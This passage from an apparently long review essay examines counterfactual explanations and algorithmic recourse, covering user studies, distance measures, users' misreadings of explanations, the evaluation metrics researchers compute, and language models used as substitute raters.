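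König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call the two results acceptance and improvement. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Symptoms are good evidence of infection, so the model relies on them. A visitor who takes cough drops may change the model's prediction, but he is as infectious as before. The researchers therefore propose recommending the least costly action that satisfies

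P(Y = 1 after the action, given the person's features) ≥ γ

Here Y = 1 means that the person is actually in the desired state, such as being free of infection or able to repay, and γ is the confidence required. An ordinary counterfactual search uses the model's decision instead of Y. The method from König and colleagues never recommends changing symptoms, because they are an effect of infection and changing them can't change Y. It requires at least a diagram of the causal relationships. König and colleagues tested it on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

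One argument is that lenders and applicants both benefit from advice that makes applicants more likely to repay. If a lender promises to honour advice that changes only the model's decision, it commits itself to approving people it should refuse. If it makes no promise, applicants may follow the advice and then find that the model has changed. A real improvement will count in their favour under any accurate model, including a new one.

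The advice can cause the model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Successful applicants tend to have either a master's degree or a busy record on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many may use tools that post automatically. Activity then stops being a sign of skill. Once the company retrains its model on the new applicants, activity no longer improves their chances, and the people who followed the advice are rejected again. Applicants who earn a master's degree learn something from it, so the degree will probably still count in their favor after retraining.

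König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that recommendations can make themselves invalid in this way if they change the effects of being qualified or depend on those effects. In their experiments, this often happened to counterfactual explanations, whereas improvement-focused recommendations stayed valid in a wide range of settings.

This is a strong argument against using counterfactuals as standing advice to large numbers of people. It is weaker for a single applicant, who may just want the easiest way to get a loan and whose behaviour won't change the model. Improvement-focused advice also leaves out things a person might want to contest. A visitor with a cough from asthma needs to know that the model reacted to the cough, even though suppressing it would improve nothing. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup accept that contesting a decision requires an explanation that is true to the model,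 and that gaming may be justified when the model's task is morally questionable.

### What people say they would do

Algorithms that minimise distance are based on the assumption that people are more willing to accept and carry out small changes. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) tested this with 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants imagined applying for one and submitted a profile of 16 items, such as their position at work and their hours of telework. Two weeks later they were told that an AI system had rejected them, and they rated five plans for getting approved, including on whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry it out.

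Participants rated how reasonable each plan was and how willing they were to act on it. Excluding plans that participants considered impossible for them left 1,738 ratings of each kind. Ratings of reasonableness had no significant relation to a plan's distance or to the number of features it changed. Willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off.

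Small changes seemed doable but often failed to convince people as reasons. One participant was given a plan to telework for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, commented "Almost same" and gave it the lowest rating as an explanation. Another gave the top rating to a plan that included rising from employee to company president, because "The career is too different". A single counterfactual explanation is supposed to give both the reason for a refusal and a way to reverse it, but these ratings suggest that the change that does one best may do the other poorly.

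The sceptical participants were right, though. The imaginary lender rejected everyone because the loan came to a third of their annual income, above its limit of a quarter. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the plans and built them from the other features of people who earned enough. More telework would not have changed the lender's decision, so these were not valid counterfactuals. People might find a small change more convincing if it addressed the real reason for the rejection. This flaw matters less for the results on willingness to act, because people could judge the effort either way, but those results still only show what people said they would do about an imaginary loan.

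People also tend to prefer a cause they can do something about to a more direct one they can't. In *One counterfactual does not make an explanation* (Butz, Hommersom and colleagues, 2022), participants chose between pairs of explanations. In one pair, the first explanation was that a person would not have heartburn if she had less stomach acid, and the second was that she would not have it if she had eaten a banana. In 402 of 637 choices, people picked the explanation whose cause they rated as easier to change. The preference was clear for heartburn (70%) and car accidents (64%), but not statistically significant for loans (57%).

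The researchers decided in advance which cause in each pair was more actionable, but participants' ratings agreed in only 396 of the 637 cases. Designers who use a single list of actionable features for everyone will probably be wrong about many of their users.

Even sensible general rules help only in some settings. Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022), in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, compared the method of Wachter and colleagues with CARE, a newer method that keeps related features consistent. They set CARE so that it never changed a person's gender or race or lowered their age. Of 135 people who judged suggestions for a fictional person, 113 preferred CARE.

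When the model predicted whether Charlie would pass a school subject, participants also thought he could more realistically act on CARE's suggestions than on the older method's. When it predicted whether he earned more than $50,000 a year, their answers to this question did not differ significantly between the two methods. The older method often changed only Charlie's age. To pass the school subject he had to be younger, which is impossible, and to earn more than $50,000 he had to be older, which happens without any action by him. Participants' overall preference for CARE is hard to interpret because they always saw CARE first and it offered five suggestions, while the older method offered one.

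### Personal weights and limits

If the same change is harder for some people than for others, the distance measure could account for how hard it is for each person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing each change by the feature's range, then multiplying the result by a weight for how hard that feature is for the person to change.

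In a pilot study, the researchers set the weights themselves. They showed 20 people 20 rejected loan applications, each with two alternatives that would have been approved. In each pair, one alternative was closer to the application by plain proximity, and the other was closer by the researchers' weights. People chose the one closer by plain proximity in about 64% of cases, and the one that changed fewer features in about 69%.

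Choudhury and colleagues selected only pairs on which the plain and weighted distances disagreed, so the 64% figure doesn't show how often plain proximity matches people's choices in general. People chose the alternative favoured by the weights only 36% of the time, so the researchers' guesses about what others find hard were worse than no weights at all. One participant, for instance, would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrow less.

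For the main study, the researchers estimated weights for each person. In a first interview, 41 people chose between two alternatives for each of 25 rejected applications, imagining themselves as the applicant. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices, in which the probability that someone would rather change feature i than feature j is

exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

A high β means the person is relatively willing to change that feature, so the weight is −β. In a second interview, participants chose between alternatives that were closer by plain proximity and alternatives that were closer by the participants' own weights. They picked the latter 80% of the time on average, and only two of the 41 picked them less than half the time.

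Suppose our applicant's weights are 1 for income, 4 for the loan amount and 2 for the credit score, because she needs the full $12,000 and thinks she could get a better-paid job.

| Single change | Distance divided by range | Her weight | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by $2,000 | 0.20 | 1 | **0.20** |
| Loan down by $4,000 | **0.10** | 4 | 0.40 |
| Credit score up by 80 | 0.145 | 2 | 0.29 |

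The smaller loan was the closest change before, but is now the furthest, and the bank should tell her about her income instead.

The second interview also showed how large a change participants would accept. The interviewer made a change larger step by step until the participant switched to the other option or refused both. One participant ruled out raising their income by more than 20%, because that would mean changing jobs. Another would not accept a target credit score above 780, which would take years of on-time payments. People's choices did not depend on whether the figures were round.

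If our applicant can't raise her income by more than 20% either, the most she can earn is $3,600. Under her weights, the closest approved application then combines that income with a credit score of 696 (7.2 − 12 + 4.8 = 0). Its distance is 0.26, slightly less than the 0.29 for improving her credit score alone. Without the limit, the closest approved application changed only one feature, so the limit also makes the best explanation less sparse.

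Choudhury and colleagues combined both findings in a two-stage model of how people choose. People first discard any option that exceeds one of their limits, then choose the remaining option with the smallest weighted distance. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices, but the researchers derived it from the same study and warn that the result may partly reflect overfitting. The 32 choices also test only the second stage, because in each case both options were within the person's limits.

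In the other 337 of the 369 cases, people found at most one of the two options acceptable. So for most of these decisions, it hardly mattered how the algorithm measured distance, because a suggested change that exceeds someone's limits is useless to her, however small it is by the algorithm's measure.

If an algorithm respects everyone's limits, it will have no useful advice for some people. Suppose an applicant can't earn more, needs all $12,000 and can't get her credit score above 700. The best she can do is 6 − 12 + 5 = −1, so the bank will refuse her. A standard algorithm would still tell her to borrow $8,000, and its developers would count that advice as a success.

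*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports computational experiments on recommendations that account for what each person can change and would prefer to change. Excluding the features that each person could not change made the recommendations substantially less valid and less computationally plausible. Accounting for preferences about which features were harder to change had milder effects, but the algorithm still sometimes recommended changing the features people least wanted to change. Taking individual limits into account also revealed differences between social groups in how much effort the recommendations required and how plausible they were. An evaluation that assumes everyone can change the same features would not show these differences.

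A bank could ask applicants for their weights and limits, as some tools do, but Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this. To give advice that respects an applicant's autonomy, the bank may need to know about her health, family and plans, and sharing that information reduces her autonomy in another way. Lawyers also learn such things about their clients, but they have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. A bank has no such duty to an applicant it has refused, and Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring whether the law should impose one. The bank could instead offer many alternatives or let applicants try out different values themselves, but with enough answers applicants could reconstruct the model, which companies want to keep secret.

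### Exact advice against a list of reasons

Another option is to give applicants less exact advice and leave the planning to them. This is roughly how US credit law works. Lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but need not state what would have been enough. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested whether people plan better with counterfactual explanations or with lists of such reasons in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025).

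In one study, participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had up to five stars in each of four skills, and every course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. They had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was short of money and might be evicted. The model that decided on applications used only the stars, so the explanations could not reflect the urgency or the timetable.

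In the first experiment, participants saw either a counterfactual with the number of stars that would have been enough, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The student could complete the courses in the counterfactual in two semesters with some timetables but needed three with others, where a different selection would have got the student accepted after two. Two further experiments compared the list with importance scores, shown as bars, and with a pair of counterfactuals. Each experiment's analysis included about 100 people. In the table, the second figure in each cell is for the list.

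| Compared with the list | Accepted | Semesters, suitable timetable | Semesters, unsuitable timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Importance scores | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 |

One counterfactual did not get significantly more students accepted than the list, even though it named a combination that was certain to work. It saved a little time when the timetable suited it and added almost half a semester when it didn't. Most participants given the counterfactual followed it. Participants given the list more often mentioned time when explaining their choices, and many moved on to the second most important skill if courses in the first came too late.

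Showing participants two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate considerably. When one of them fitted the timetable, participants usually found it, and students were also accepted sooner than with the list (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither fitted, some participants felt they had to follow one anyway.

In both experiments, about three quarters of participants preferred the counterfactuals to the list, mainly because the counterfactuals were more specific. This specificity probably also explains the delays, since a complete plan gives people little reason to look for another one and doesn't help them find it.

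The task favoured the list because every course added exactly one star. This put all four skills on the same scale, so participants could turn a ranking of skills directly into a choice of courses. The loan applicant can't do this, because knowing which features counted most doesn't tell her how far to change them. The acceptance rates for the list might therefore be much lower in lending. Upadhyay and colleagues' result proves, as they claim, that counterfactuals can fail when the algorithm doesn't know people's circumstances. It doesn't establish how often they fail, because that depends on how often those circumstances conflict with the advice, and the researchers built that conflict into the timetables.

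The participants were also planning for fictional students, with a bonus of at most ten cents per application. Barocas and colleagues proposed following real applicants over time to record which changes people in similar positions made before they were approved. These records would include how long the changes took and what side effects they had, which a distance formula leaves out. A bank could then tell the applicant how others who earned $3,000 a month eventually got their loans.

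## What users wrongly infer from a true counterfactual

A suggested change can mislead an applicant even when it is true of the model and within her reach. Suppose the bank measures distance in median absolute deviations and tells her that a credit score of 720 would have been enough. This means only that the bank's model approves an application with an income of $3,000, a loan of $12,000 and a credit score of 720, but she may conclude much more from it.

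| What she may conclude | What the bank's formula gives |
|---|---|
| "I have to raise my credit score" | A loan of $8,000 or an income of $5,000 would also have been enough |
| "Getting halfway there would help" | At 680 she scores −2, and the bank still refuses $12,000 |
| "720 is enough for a loan like this" | A friend with a score of 720 who earns $2,500 scores −1 |

Getting halfway, to 680, would still get her a $10,000 loan from this bank (6 − 10 + 4 = 0). At another bank, differences between scores below 720 might not matter, so reaching 680 would not help her get even a smaller loan. Both banks could truthfully give her the same explanation.

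### Enough is not the same as needed

A change is sufficient if it reverses the decision while everything else stays the same. It is necessary if the applicant can't get approval without it. Raising her credit score to 720 is sufficient but not necessary. If the bank automatically refused everyone below 700, a score of 700 would be necessary, but it wouldn't be sufficient for her (6 − 12 + 5 = −1).

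*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* draws a related distinction between sufficient and necessary reasons. A sufficient reason gives new values that would lead to a different decision. A necessary reason identifies part of the current input that can't be replaced with any other value without changing the decision.

The paper's example is a program that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It chooses the beach whenever the weather is hot, and only then. Heat is therefore a necessary reason for going to the beach, and "if it had not been hot" covers both mild and freezing weather. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the program chooses the cinema. It would have chosen the mountains if the friend had liked skiing, so skiing is a sufficient reason for going to the mountains. But on a mild day it chooses the cinema even if the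 friend likes skiing, so skiing is sufficient only if the temperature stays freezing.

According to this analysis, nearly all existing methods give sufficient reasons like the one in the skiing example, which hold for one case as long as its other features stay the same. The paper argues that necessary reasons suit people better because they are more concise, but it did not test this with users. It also proves that no method can give a necessary reason for every decision. The refused loan has none, because she would still be refused if her income, loan amount or credit score were slightly different.

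For most loan decisions, a sufficient change is probably the best a bank can offer. But the statement "You needed a credit score of 720" is false, because it presents a sufficient change as a necessary one.

### Which feature matters most

The applicant may also wrongly conclude that her credit score matters most. Over the full range of values in the bank's records, the loan amount can change the model's score by 40 points, the credit score by 27.5 and income by 20. Compared with the average applicant, she loses two points each for her income and her loan amount, and one for her credit score.

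The credit score does come first if "matters" refers to ordinary differences between applicants. One median absolute deviation is worth 4 points for the credit score, 3 for income and 2.5 for the loan. The explanation picked the same feature because, when a model simply adds up points, the closest single change is always to the feature that yields the most points per unit of distance. Her guess is therefore right under the bank's distance measure, but she doesn't know which measure the bank used. If the bank had scaled distance by each feature's range, the same reasoning would have led her to the loan. The inference also fails if the bank excludes some features as not actionable, or if its algorithm only counts how many features change.

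Users can also be wrong about whether a feature helped or hurt them. Another applicant with the same income and loan but a credit score of 700 scores −1, and would also be told that 720 would have been enough. Her credit score is 40 points above average and added two more points to her total than an average credit score would have, but she might think it counted against her.

People do make both mistakes. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Seven of them took the features in a counterfactual explanation to be the most important ones for the original score. Four inferred from the direction of the suggested change whether the current value had helped or hurt the score. All nine understood that the applicant would have to make the suggested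 changes together. The interviewers asked which three features had the biggest impact. That question implies that there is an answer to find, so people may make the first mistake less often when nobody asks it.

### Stated and unstated information

A larger study let people answer that they couldn't tell. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK four types of explanation for a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven health measures:

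- a counterfactual, for example that the model would have predicted a low risk for someone if their glucose level had been 150 and their body mass index (BMI) 30
- a bar chart of each feature's importance to the model overall
- a decision surface, which is a chart of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- the model itself, as either a formula or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. One was about information given in the explanation. The other could not be settled from the explanation, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For the counterfactual, the second statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features for this person.

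Participants judged stated information correctly 85% of the time with the decision surface, 68% with feature importance, 53% with counterfactuals and 50% with the model itself. On unstated information, they did significantly better with counterfactuals than with the other three, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among three answers.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. Participants rated feature importance and the decision surface as easier to understand than counterfactuals, but misread both more often. So a designer who chose the explanation users rated easiest would have picked one of those they over-interpreted most.

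The results don't show that harder explanations are generally safer. Participants found the model itself the hardest to understand, yet they did not recognise its limits significantly more often than the limits of the two easy explanations. People who understood the stated information well were also not significantly worse at spotting what was missing.

The scoring may also have made counterfactuals look harder to understand and less misleading than they are. "Cannot infer" was always wrong for information the explanation stated and always right for information it left out. If counterfactuals confused people, and some chose "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know", they would have lost marks on the stated information and gained them on the unstated information. The researchers found that less confident participants did not choose this answer significantly more often, but that check pooled all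 four explanations.

The statements about stated information raise another doubt. Two of those for the counterfactual were that lowering BMI alone would have been enough and that a glucose level of 160 with a BMI of 35 would not have been. Participants could judge these only if the suggested change was the smallest that works, which counterfactual explanations don't always guarantee. For example, an algorithm that suggests only real past cases might tell the loan applicant that 750 would have been enough, even if 720 would have been too. A participant who considered this had good reason to answer "cannot infer", but the researchers would have marked that answer wrong.

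The comparison with the decision surface is the fairest because participants judged the same unstated claim about BMI and glucose for both explanations. For feature importance, they judged unstated claims such as whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk. Many people already believe it would, so participants may have answered from general knowledge.

Participants who misjudged unstated information were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. The difference was significant for feature importance and the model itself, but not for counterfactuals or the decision surface, so there is little evidence that people who read too much into counterfactuals are especially confident.

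### Who chooses among the true explanations

Users' mistakes about a factor's importance are more serious when the company that made the decision also selects the scenario. The bank can switch the explanation from the loan amount to the credit score just by changing how it scales distances. If it also sells a credit-monitoring service, it has a reason to prefer the credit score. A lender whose model relied on age could keep age out of its explanations whenever some other change would also reverse the decision.

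Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, imagine a market in which companies sell advertising space next to their explanations. In their example, an employer's software rejects Sally's job application. It would have invited her to an interview if she had either known the programming language Python or held an MBA from a top business school. Learning Python is probably much easier for her. But if business schools pay more for advertisements, the employer earns more by telling her about the MBA.

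To estimate how much such choices could be worth, Greene and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and used DiCE to explain its decisions about 330 applicants. They assumed that a click on an advertisement was worth ten times as much if the explanation mentioned property, housing, telephone or employment. They then compared three ways of raising revenue with DiCE's standard settings:

| What the lender does | Increase in advertising revenue |
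|---|---|
| Searches first for explanations that use the four valuable features | 110% |
| Adds "telephone" to every explanation that lacks it | 151% |
| Refuses more applicants, who are assumed to click more | 229% |

The size of these increases depends heavily on the assumed prices, and Greene and colleagues expect companies that care about their reputation to show some restraint. But the first strategy requires no false statement, only a different setting in the software. The second usually produces a change that would still reverse the decision, so the lender could defend the explanation as true. Applicants who assume that every feature in an explanation matters would still wrongly conclude that having a telephone does.

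An applicant who sees one explanation can't detect any of this, because she doesn't know what the alternatives were. Showing her several explanations would reveal more, though the company would still choose which ones. Greene and colleagues call for independent audits of explanation quality, which would need access to the scenarios the company didn't show.

### Whether stating the limits would help

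An obvious remedy is for companies to state what their explanations leave open. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose putting this on a card with each explanation. The advice on their sample card is for a refused applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. The card also states that this will work only if she doesn't open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a change in her job might alter the decision. The company has to work out these conditions because the applicant has no access to the model.

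The card is mainly about whether the advice will keep working as her circumstances change. It doesn't mention whether something other than savings would have been enough, or how much savings count compared with other features. It also opens by saying that the system refused the loan "because you do not have savings", which could encourage the mistake that seven of the nine interviewees made. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misinterpretation.

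Xuan and colleagues doubt that stating the limits is enough, because an explanation leaves out too much to list and people may not know how to apply the warnings. They suggest adding a second explanation that supplies the missing information, such as importance scores alongside a counterfactual. But this did not reliably correct the nine interviewees' misunderstandings. After reading about feature importance, one still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

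Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi then ran an experiment with 316 people to test whether stating the limits would help, either alone or with a second explanation. Participants saw either feature importance scores or curves that showed how the prediction would change as one feature varied. A third saw only the explanation and a short note about its purpose. Another third could question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question and why. For the rest, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation".

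| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

All the differences within each row were significant. People may have improved partly because they learned from the chatbot that "cannot tell" was often the right answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because those who saw feature importance also improved on the questions they could answer from it, from 67.6% to about 80% with either version of the chatbot.

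This is good evidence that stating limits can work, but the conditions were favourable. Participants had to ask the chatbot at least ten questions, and it gave its warnings in response to what they wanted to know. A bank's standard note would reach applicants who hadn't asked anything, and many might skip it.

The experiment also left out counterfactuals, so it didn't test the loan applicant's mistakes. The bank could address two of them by adding that raising her credit score to 720 was one of several changes that would have been enough, and that the score did not necessarily count most. Researchers could test whether this helps by showing people the explanation with and without the addition, then asking them which feature mattered most and what else would have worked.

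## Whether computed quality scores match people's ratings

Developers of counterfactual methods usually report computed scores, such as proximity and sparsity, and rarely test the methods on people. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) counted several kinds of user test in their review of 117 papers, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, which Warren and colleagues cite.

| What they counted | Result |
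|---|---|
| Papers with a user study of any kind | 36 of 117 (31%) |
| Papers that tested a specific counterfactual method on users | 21% |
| Papers proposing a method that tested it on users | 25 of 100 |
| Papers proposing a method that compared it with another on users | 7 of 100 |

The 21% is probably the same 25 papers as a share of all 117, although the survey's abstract gives it as a share of the 100 methods. Later papers report these figures inconsistently. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* gives 21% as the share of studies with any user evaluation, which was actually 31%. It applies the 7% to comparisons between methods, while *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* applies it to tests of the specific claims made for a method. Keane and colleagues use the 7% both ways. Papers from 2025 still cite these counts, which cover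 research only up to 2021.

Keane and colleagues also object that computed scores often test a method against its own assumptions. A method that allows only typical inputs will score well on typicality, whether or not anyone believes its explanations. A counterfactual can also be very close to the original input and still make no sense, such as a house with 2.312 rooms instead of two. Such scores could still be useful if they matched people's judgments, which researchers can check by collecting ratings and computing scores for the same explanations.

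### Seven scores and 167 raters

Liedeker and colleagues compared computed scores with people's ratings in 2026, using explanations of three models. One classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, one assigned people to seven obesity levels, and one predicted heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise and selected 85 that reflected the variety of computed scores. Each participant rated 12 explanations, and each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

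Liedeker and colleagues asked participants whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, then averaged the five answers into a combined score. The accuracy question is about the model, not the explanation, so the combined score depends partly on whether people agree with a prediction that a mushroom is poisonous.

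Three of the seven computed measures were the number of features changed, the distance from the original input and the distance from the training data. A fourth, diversity, measured how unrelated the changed features were. The others need more explanation:

- The oracle score multiplies the probability that the model gives the new class by the probability that a second, separately trained model gives it.
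- Completeness takes the five features that mattered most to the original prediction and works out how much of their total importance belongs to features the explanation changes.
- The trust score compares the changed input's distance from two groups of training examples.

For the trust score, the formula is

trust score = average distance to the three nearest examples of the closest other class / average distance to the three nearest examples of the predicted class

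Suppose the loan applicant's $8,000 application is an average distance of 0.04 from the three nearest approved applications in the bank's records and 0.06 from the three nearest refused ones. Its trust score is 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5. A score above 1 means the application is more like the approved ones than the refused ones. The score doesn't measure people's trust.

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined ratings (r = 0.307, p = .004). It accounted for about 9% of the variation in the ratings (0.307²). The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1.

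Some correlations were stronger within individual subjects than in the combined data. For mushrooms, the number of changed features, both distances, and diversity correlated negatively with detail, satisfaction and the combined score, with values from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings, with values from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. The opposite correlations for diversity in mushrooms and obesity largely cancel out when the data are combined. A developer who wanted to use diversity as a quality score would first have to find out whether higher diversity goes with better or worse ratings for their subject.

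### Which way the preferences ran

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred mushroom explanations with fewer and smaller changes, and obesity explanations with more information. That conclusion depends on how they coded the answers. Participants used a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so lower numbers meant better ratings. A negative correlation between changes and ratings shows a preference for fewer changes only if the researchers reversed the scale, and they don't mention doing so.

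The average ratings they report appear to be on the original scale, not the reversed one. Understandability has the lowest average of the five, at 1.87. On the original scale, this means people found the explanations fairly understandable. On the reversed scale, it would mean they mostly didn't, and that understandability was the explanations' greatest weakness. That would be surprising, because when Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about a credit risk model in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, about 75% of participants found counterfactual explanations understandable.

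If the correlations also use the original scale, all the preferences are reversed. People would have preferred mushroom explanations that changed more, and higher trust scores would have gone with worse ratings.

The 2024 study offers some support for this reading. Its 280 participants rated explanations with one, two or three features. About 35% found the detail sufficient with one feature, 50% with two and 60% with three. If the researchers' interpretation of the mushroom results is right, people in that study rated the detail as less sufficient when explanations changed more features, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. But the studies covered different topics, so the direction of the correlations remains uncertain, though their strength is the same either way.

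The 2024 study also tested whether simpler explanations are better. Participants saw either plain reasons, counterfactuals, or more complex statements that added what would not have changed the decision. Overall, participants rated explanations with two features the most understandable, and Liedeker and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" at medium complexity. But counterfactuals got similar ratings regardless of the number of features. The peak at two comes from combining the three types, because plain reasons became more understandable with more features while the complex statements became less so.

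These ratings therefore give little support for minimising the number of changed features. Keane and colleagues also cite experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one.

### What the weak correlations rule out

The 2026 study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more within each dataset. But even a good measure can correlate only weakly with people's ratings if the explanations differ little or people disagree about them.

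Both problems probably affected this study. All the explanations came from one method, and all were valid. Their combined scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, so there was little variation for the measures to predict. Individual raters also agreed poorly with one another, and even the averages had modest reliability. If half the variation in average ratings came from chance differences in who rated each explanation, a measure that perfectly captured the rest would have a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with those ratings.

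Liedeker and colleagues also tested whether combinations of the seven measures could predict people's ratings better than single measures. They tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each model on explanations it had not been fitted to. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average rating every time, and negative for anything worse. The average R² was −1.25 for linear models and −0.47 for random forests, the most successful kind. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination of three measures reached 0.33, but adding more measures made the predictions worse.

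The researchers take this as a sign that the measures don't complement one another, but the evidence is weak because each model learned from only 20 to 24 explanations at a time. A model with seven inputs and so few examples easily fits chance patterns, so adding measures could make predictions worse even if each measure contained useful information. The researchers calculated that reliably detecting an R² of 0.15 would take about 89 explanations per dataset.

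The study shows that developers can't assume a good score on these measures means a good explanation for users. It leaves open whether better measures, or the same measures adjusted to the subject, could predict people's ratings.

### What goes with satisfaction

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025) made some explanations bad on purpose to avoid a narrow range of quality. Their dataset, CounterEval, contains 30 scenarios based on the output of counterfactual algorithms. The researchers altered some of these, for example to recommend changes that nobody could make. They had each of 206 people rate every scenario on overall satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. They excluded 10 people for careless or suspicious answers. The average satisfaction rating for a scenario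 ranged from 1.4 to 5.21 on a six-point scale.

"Trust" has yet another meaning here. Participants rated whether they believed that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome.

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, used these data to work out which qualities go with satisfaction. Their linear model is approximately

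satisfaction = 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + 0.08 × complexity + 0.07 × consistency + 0.02 × fairness − 0.07 × understandability

If one explanation scores 5 for feasibility and another scores 2, and their other ratings are the same, the model predicts that satisfaction with the first will be about 1.1 points higher. The seven ratings together explain about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five still explain 58%, because people who rate an explanation highly on one quality tend to rate it highly on others.

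This could explain why the computed measures matched people's ratings so poorly. Liedeker and colleagues tested seven, and none measures whether a person could make the change or believes it would work. Feasibility hardly applies to mushrooms, since a mushroom can't change its odour.

Feasibility and trust predict satisfaction partly because of how the researchers worded the questions. Participants rated satisfaction by judging whether the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". An explanation can hardly do that if its advice is impossible or wouldn't work. Someone who wanted to know why the model made its decision, or to contest it, might care about other qualities.

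In one scenario, a woman with a high-school education who works 20 hours a week is told that she must get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. A degree would be enough to change the model's prediction, but the wording presents it as necessary and as advice about her actual salary. Participants who rated their trust in this suggestion were probably judging whether degrees raise people's pay, which they could do without learning anything about the model.

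### Language models as substitute raters

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to get ratings from language models instead. Domnich, Välja and colleagues divided the average CounterEval ratings into low, medium and high and had several models predict the category. Guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4 was right 63% of the time without training on the ratings, and two versions of Llama 3, a family of open models, reached 85% after training on them.

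That 85% comes from a test in which the models had already seen the same scenarios with ratings for other qualities. Because the qualities correlate strongly, a model could partly infer a scenario's satisfaction rating from its feasibility rating. The best accuracy on six scenarios that were new to the models was 81%. It varied by quality, with 88% for satisfaction but only 67% for feasibility and 50% for trust, the two qualities most closely tied to satisfaction. Training had not improved the predictions for trust. This test had only 48 ratings, so even the overall figure is uncertain by at least 11 percentage points in either direction.

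These models are now old, and newer ones can judge some properties of an explanation very well. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three models on explanations of denied requests and compared their ratings with an exact check of whether the advice would work. When asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna rated working advice above failing advice in about 97% of comparisons. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, did so in only 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked whether the explanation's reasons were correct, the three models approved 84% to 89% of explanations, and their ratings hardly distinguished working advice from failing advice.

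A small change in the question can therefore make a judge's ratings useless for a given purpose, and researchers are already reusing rating questions in new settings. *iFlip* (2026), a method that explains text classifiers by editing the text, has a language model rate its explanations using three CounterEval questions word for word. One asks whether the suggested actions are practical and realistic. That question makes sense for advice such as studying longer, but it is unclear what action an edited sentence suggests.

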